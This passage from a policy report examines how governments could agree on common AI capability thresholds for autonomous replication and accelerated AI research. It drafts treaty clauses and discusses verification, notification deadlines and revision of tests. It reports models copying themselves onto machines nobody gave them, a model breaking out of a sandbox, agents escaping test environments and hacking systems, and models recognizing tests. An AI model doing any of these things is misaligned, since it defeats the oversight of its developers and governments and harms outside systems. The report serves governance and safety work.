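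The measure looks backward because developers achieved a new model's gains before they could use that model for research. Progress should be faster still once they have it. Anterola and colleagues therefore conclude that the threshold is conservative, meaning that a company that crosses it has almost certainly accelerated. That helps avoid false alarms but is a drawback for a government worried about acting too late. By the time anyone can confirm three months at five times the trend, the company has made fifteen months' worth of progress at the usual rate. The calculation also normally relies on release dates, so the company may have been using its latest model internally for some time, and it could delay a release to stay under the threshold.

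### Which is easier to agree on

Automated AI research is easier to define than autonomous replication. The companies' thresholds for it all concern the rate of progress, and simple arithmetic connects two of them. Replication has several competing definitions, and most of the disagreement about whether models can do it comes from people using different ones.

Replication is easier to measure in time, because a laboratory can test a model in an isolated network before release, and a success is direct evidence of the ability. The rate of AI progress is easy to calculate from published scores, but only after the progress has happened, and the scores don't show its cause. A company might have sped up because it bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on benchmarks of AI research skills have also risen faster. They also argue that faster progress deserves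 extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it makes the other dangers arrive sooner.

Agreement is probably easier on replication as well. Experts from both sides have already endorsed the principle, and developers have little commercial use for a model that takes over other people's machines. But developers are actively trying to make research faster. A government that agreed to slow it down would worry about falling behind, so a duty to notify is more realistic than a limit. The Beijing statement put replication and improvement into a single red line, but negotiators should separate them so that an argument over research speed doesn't delay an agreement on replication.

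### Two draft clauses

A clause on replication could read:

> A model crosses the threshold if, with its safeguards off and no human help after the first instruction, it can obtain a machine that nobody gave it and start a working copy of itself or another model there, and that copy can do the same. Testers shall use an isolated network with ordinary defenses. If a model succeeds only without those defenses, the developer shall notify the parties. If it succeeds with them, the developer shall secure the weights against theft, including by the model itself, and shall not publish them without the parties' agreement.

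The Fudan systems of 2024 would not have crossed this threshold, because they already had the computer they used. The developers of the models that made chains of copies in May 2026 would have had to send a notice. Under this wording, the only test for whether installing another model counts is whether the result can spread. There is no separate test for resisting shutdown, because a program that keeps making copies can survive the removal of any one of them.

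This clause would not cover every escape. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Claude Mythos broke out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, without moving its weights. Governments would need to create a separate duty to report such incidents. As in the clause on biological weapons, the restriction on publishing weights would be the most disputed part, particularly in China. But once people have downloaded a model that can spread, its developer cannot recall it.

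For AI research, the clause could use extra progress instead of a multiple:

> A developer crosses the threshold when, over any period of three to twelve months, its models' scores on an agreed index rise by a full year's progress more than the 2024 trend predicts. Auditors shall date each model from its first internal use. A developer that expects to cross the threshold within a year shall notify the parties confidentially and give them its evidence.

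Progress at twice the trend rate for a year would meet this definition, as would five times the rate for three months or anything in between. Mythos Preview would not have crossed the threshold in April, but at 2.7 times the trend, Anthropic would have crossed it after a little over seven months. Anthropic's declaration in November suggests that it would at least have had to notify the other parties by then.

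OpenAI would have the most reason to object, because a long, moderate acceleration would cross this threshold but not its own. It might accept the threshold if crossing it led at first only to an outside audit. The parties would also have to decide who adds new benchmarks to the index as the old ones become too easy for models, since the choice of benchmarks could affect whether a developer crosses the threshold.

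## Adopting, checking and revising a shared threshold

A draft clause on biological weapons or replication has no force until governments adopt it. The forum they choose affects who can check the threshold and how hard it will be to replace an outdated test.

### Where to adopt it

A treaty binds governments and can set penalties for breaches, but it is slow to negotiate and often slower to amend. Negotiators of the GHS judged that a binding mechanism was not feasible, and the current US government is hostile to one for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

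Standards bodies are better suited to writing test methods than to setting thresholds. American, Chinese and European engineers already sit on the same international standards committees, but these bodies have no mandate to decide how much danger is tolerable. They are also slow. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for AI standards in 2023. They approved the first in 2026, and participants in a July discussion counted that approval among the summer's successes, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

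The network of AI institutes has moved faster, publishing its first common guidance less than two years after it began work. Its members run the tests themselves, so they know which instructions cause problems. But the network cannot bind governments, and China is not a member.

A channel between the United States and China would need agreement from only two governments, and most leading developers are based in those two countries. Other countries would have to accept a threshold they had no part in setting, and a dispute over an unrelated issue, such as Taiwan, might end the channel.

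Governments can also copy another jurisdiction's rule without negotiating. New York took its harm figures from California, and Brookings reports that the two states have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Copying is quick and needs no new institution, but the copier has no say in later changes to the original rule.

The most workable arrangement would probably use several of these forums. The United States and China could agree on a short text that sets the threshold and the duties, and let others join. The institutes would maintain the tests, and Chinese laboratories would run them on openly available models. Other countries could copy the result into their own law. This depends on the US and Chinese governments wanting a common threshold, and there is little evidence so far that they do.

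### From Seoul to Shenzhen

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work on thresholds for severe risks and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a general declaration that set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The New Delhi summit a year later dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits, and also set no thresholds.

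Campaigners tried the UN instead. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments are still far from an agreement.

At the summits of summer 2026, countries mostly split into camps. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favor of what Brookings calls a "pro-growth approach to AI." In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country had joined and thought the exercise was more about appearances than commitments. The UN held its Global Dialogue in Geneva that month. In the consultations for it, governments prioritized building their own AI capacity,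 while nearly every other group put safety first. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that the United States and China would hold government talks on AI, although the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that their form and substance were unclear. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue in May 2026, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

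Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on September 24, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. By September 26, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it artificial intelligence throughout. Stan points out that the White House did not say what counts as an incident.

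Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

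Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Eight weeks earlier, their governments had no agreed guardrails for AI. Trump said after the meeting that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation.

Bessent reported one more specific result, that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new account comes from the American side, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

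Neither Trump nor Xi announced a capability threshold, a common test or a duty to report a dangerous model. The incident channel does not clearly create such a duty, because a model can cross a threshold in a laboratory without causing an incident. Extending the channel to cover threshold crossings would be much easier than founding a new institution, and the two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

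### Who tests, who sees the results and who announces

Three new arrangements let outsiders examine the work of American AI companies. Each could help enforce a common threshold, though none was meant to.

The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before the audit criteria are settled. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own procedures. But even if OpenAI and Anthropic both passed their audits, the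 results would not show whether OpenAI's High level matches Anthropic's threshold, unless the January standards define a common one.

Embedded assessors see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the six METR employees who now have staff-like access at the company to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

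METR works inside both companies, so it could apply one definition to each company's models and report whether the companies' verdicts agree. No other current arrangement comes as close to a common verdict. But METR has no authority to declare a threshold crossed, and outsiders must trust its judgment wherever a company has removed the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of the material on faster research. METR also cannot compare the companies' models with Chinese ones.

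The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission can therefore enforce a verdict that the developer disputes. Under the code of practice, however, each company writes its own capability tiers, so for now the Commission would hold different companies to different thresholds.

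The Commission's authority over unreleased models is also in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU would have to change its law to enforce a common threshold before models are released.

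| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sees the full results | Who can declare a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company | Company, and its auditor as far as the audit goes | Company |
| Embedded assessors | Company and assessors | Company, and assessors within their scope | Company, though assessors can publish their own view |
| EU AI Act | Company, and the Commission if it chooses | Company and Commission | Company, or the Commission under EU law |
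| US order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Government, under classification | NSA director |

The American government can also get results from its testing institute, CAISI, which has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Brookings notes that the June order does not mention testing directly, and that it is unclear whether the NSA will use CAISI's evaluations in its decisions.

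Checks between the United States and China would be lopsided. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an American institute can test those without permission, but only after release, when the weights can't be recalled. The strongest American models run on their developers' servers, so a Chinese institute would have to test them with the safeguards on. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw Chinese companies moving toward staged releases, which would leave time to check a model before its weights are published.

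Given this distrust, each government would probably have to test its own developers' models and send the others its verdict, the test conditions and any reasons for doubt. A government might keep quiet when a model had crossed the threshold to protect its companies, so any recognized laboratory should be able to report a crossing to all the parties if it gives enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the result. The developer's home government would then have a fixed period to confirm or contest the report. Any public announcement should wait until the safeguards are in place.

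### How soon to notify, and of what

Existing reporting deadlines apply to incidents and range from 72 hours in New York to 15 days in California. Fifteen days is too long for reporting that a model has crossed a threshold. SecureBio's entire examination of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, so a notice that met California's deadline could still arrive just before the model went on sale.

The International Health Regulations are a useful precedent. They require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. But because the 24 hours start with the assessment, a government can delay notification by assessing slowly. The deadline for reporting an AI capability should therefore run from the test result.

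What to report is harder. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight checks, applied in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? (Military use, for example, is not.)
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, governments escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
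4. Does it stand alone or belong to a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. If the harm is below the threshold, does containing it still require countries to cooperate?
7. Will irreversible harm have effects in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers may share?

The third check matters most for capability thresholds. A developer that discovers the theft of a model's weights can't see what the thieves do next. If the rules make it wait for confirmed harm before reporting, governments will learn of the theft too late to contain it. Gomez and Machado found this flaw when they compared their scheme with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They also found that rules written for single incidents miss harm that builds up over many small ones, and that legal tests, such as whether an incident infringed fundamental rights, are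 hard to apply quickly.

Excluding military use would be awkward for the American and Chinese governments, because their most specific understanding so far concerns military use. A crossing found in a military laboratory would be at least as dangerous as one found in a company, but neither government is likely to report it. Negotiators should expect the first agreement to cover only commercial models, and should state that limit in the text.

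### Departing from the common threshold

If the threshold is a common floor, a country may always be stricter. It should have to explain itself on request, as under the milder of the WTO's duties, but not prove its case. A country that wants to be laxer is in a different position, because its neighbors bear part of the risk. It should owe its reasons in advance. A clause could read:

> A developer shall inform its government within 72 hours of a test result that meets the threshold, even if it disputes the result. That government shall inform the other parties within a further 72 hours. A party may apply a stricter threshold and shall explain it on request. A party that intends to allow a release without the agreed safeguards shall give the other parties its reasons and supporting evidence at least 30 days beforehand.

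The American government might object to the 30 days, since its own voluntary scheme gives it at most 30 days to examine a model, and the Chinese government might object to sharing evidence. Either government could accept the first two sentences with little change to its own law, and those would be useful even without the rest.

A party may also ignore a crossing of the threshold. A government that leaves a dangerous model on the market has usually chosen to, since it has the power to make developers withdraw their models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

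The other parties could ask for a repeat test, publish their findings and close their markets to the model. None of this would stop the model from doing harm across borders, and the beef hormone dispute showed that a determined government can put up with penalties for years. Withholding computer chips would hurt more, but the United States already restricts China's access to them. It tightened those restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy, AsiaOne reports. Threatening to withhold chips has little effect on a country that is already learning to do without them. Offering chips in return for compliance might work better, though the United States would give up part of its lead.

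The agreement also has to survive a breach. If every party were released from its duties when one ignored a threshold crossing, a single model could end the agreement. Governments will want an exception like the one OpenAI reserved for itself in case a rival skips the safeguards. They could allow the other parties to suspend duties that put their own developers at a disadvantage, such as holding back a comparable model. The duties to notify and to protect model weights should continue, because a breach makes both more necessary.

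A party that wants to leave should have to give notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons. A longer period would be safer for AI, but a government that fears being trapped may refuse to join. Six months might be a reasonable compromise, with a duty to keep reporting on any model that crossed the threshold before the party left.

### Revising the test and the threshold

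The GHS is revised every two years, and in 2024 the United States was still moving to an edition that was seven years old. That schedule would be too slow for AI. Suppose each new test can distinguish between the leading models for eight months. With a review every two years, governments would have no useful test for 16 months out of 24. An annual review would reduce the gap to 4 months out of 12, and a review every six months would close it, provided a replacement was ready each time. The new test would also have to take effect everywhere on the same day, or laboratories would soon be applying different editions.

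Reviewing a threshold achieves little if the reviewers cannot change it. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The European method is quicker, which helps when the threshold needs lowering but worries developers who think it is already too low.

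Automatic expiry puts more pressure on negotiators if the old value stays in force until they agree on a new one. The old value will cover more models every year as developers improve them. This gives developers and their governments more reason than other parties to renegotiate, and they are the ones with the information needed to set a better threshold.

The third method is to let a technical committee change the test but not the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, makes a similar distinction. Its members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a decision that binds them all, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each country must ratify.

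For AI, the distinction between test and threshold is harder to maintain. Allowing more attempts at a test looks like a technical improvement, but in effect it lowers the threshold. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and raise the threshold by making the test harder. If a test is a fair measure of the threshold, the models that pass it have crossed the threshold. Once every new model passes, a committee will be tempted to adopt a harder test so that the results are informative again, which would put those models back below the threshold without acknowledging the change.

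The committee's powers should therefore depend on whether the test still works. If the answers have leaked, the software is faulty or models have learned to recognize the test, the committee should repair or replace it at once. It should run the old and new versions on the same reference models and publish any change in verdict that the fault does not explain. A new version that produced such changes would need governments' approval. If the test works and models pass it, the committee should keep it unchanged and propose a higher level, with its own duties, for governments to adopt.

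Sometimes the wording of a threshold fails, as it did with Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons. Governments cannot correct a text as quickly as a company can, but they could authorize a small group of officials to issue an interpretation that lasts until the next review. Repairing tests immediately, reviewing the levels every six months, and keeping old values in force would together suit AI better than any one of these methods alone.

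### A checklist for any proposed threshold

The following questions apply to a treaty clause, a company's policy or a line in a summit communiqué. The "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen fail the first question.

1. What must a model be able to do to cross the threshold, and whom would it be helping? Words such as "significant" and "severe" need a figure, an example or a named judge.
2. What is the comparison, and which tools may the control group use?
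3. Which test counts, with how many attempts, what computing budget, what scoring and which safeguards switched off?
4. If testers can neither demonstrate the ability nor rule it out, has the model crossed?
5. Which existing models would be over the threshold today? If the answer is all or none, is that what the drafters intended?
6. Do the duties differ between internal use, vetted customers, public access and published weights?
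7. What has to happen after a crossing, by what date, and can the developer's own government enforce it?
8. Who besides the developer can run the test, see the full results and report a crossing?
9. How soon do other governments find out, and what starts the clock?
10. May a country be stricter, and could anyone use the threshold against it in a trade dispute?
11. Which duties continue if one party ignores a crossing or leaves?
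12. Who can change the test, who can change the threshold, and what applies if they cannot agree?
13. Would the United States and China both accept it? If only one would, how much of the danger would it still cover?
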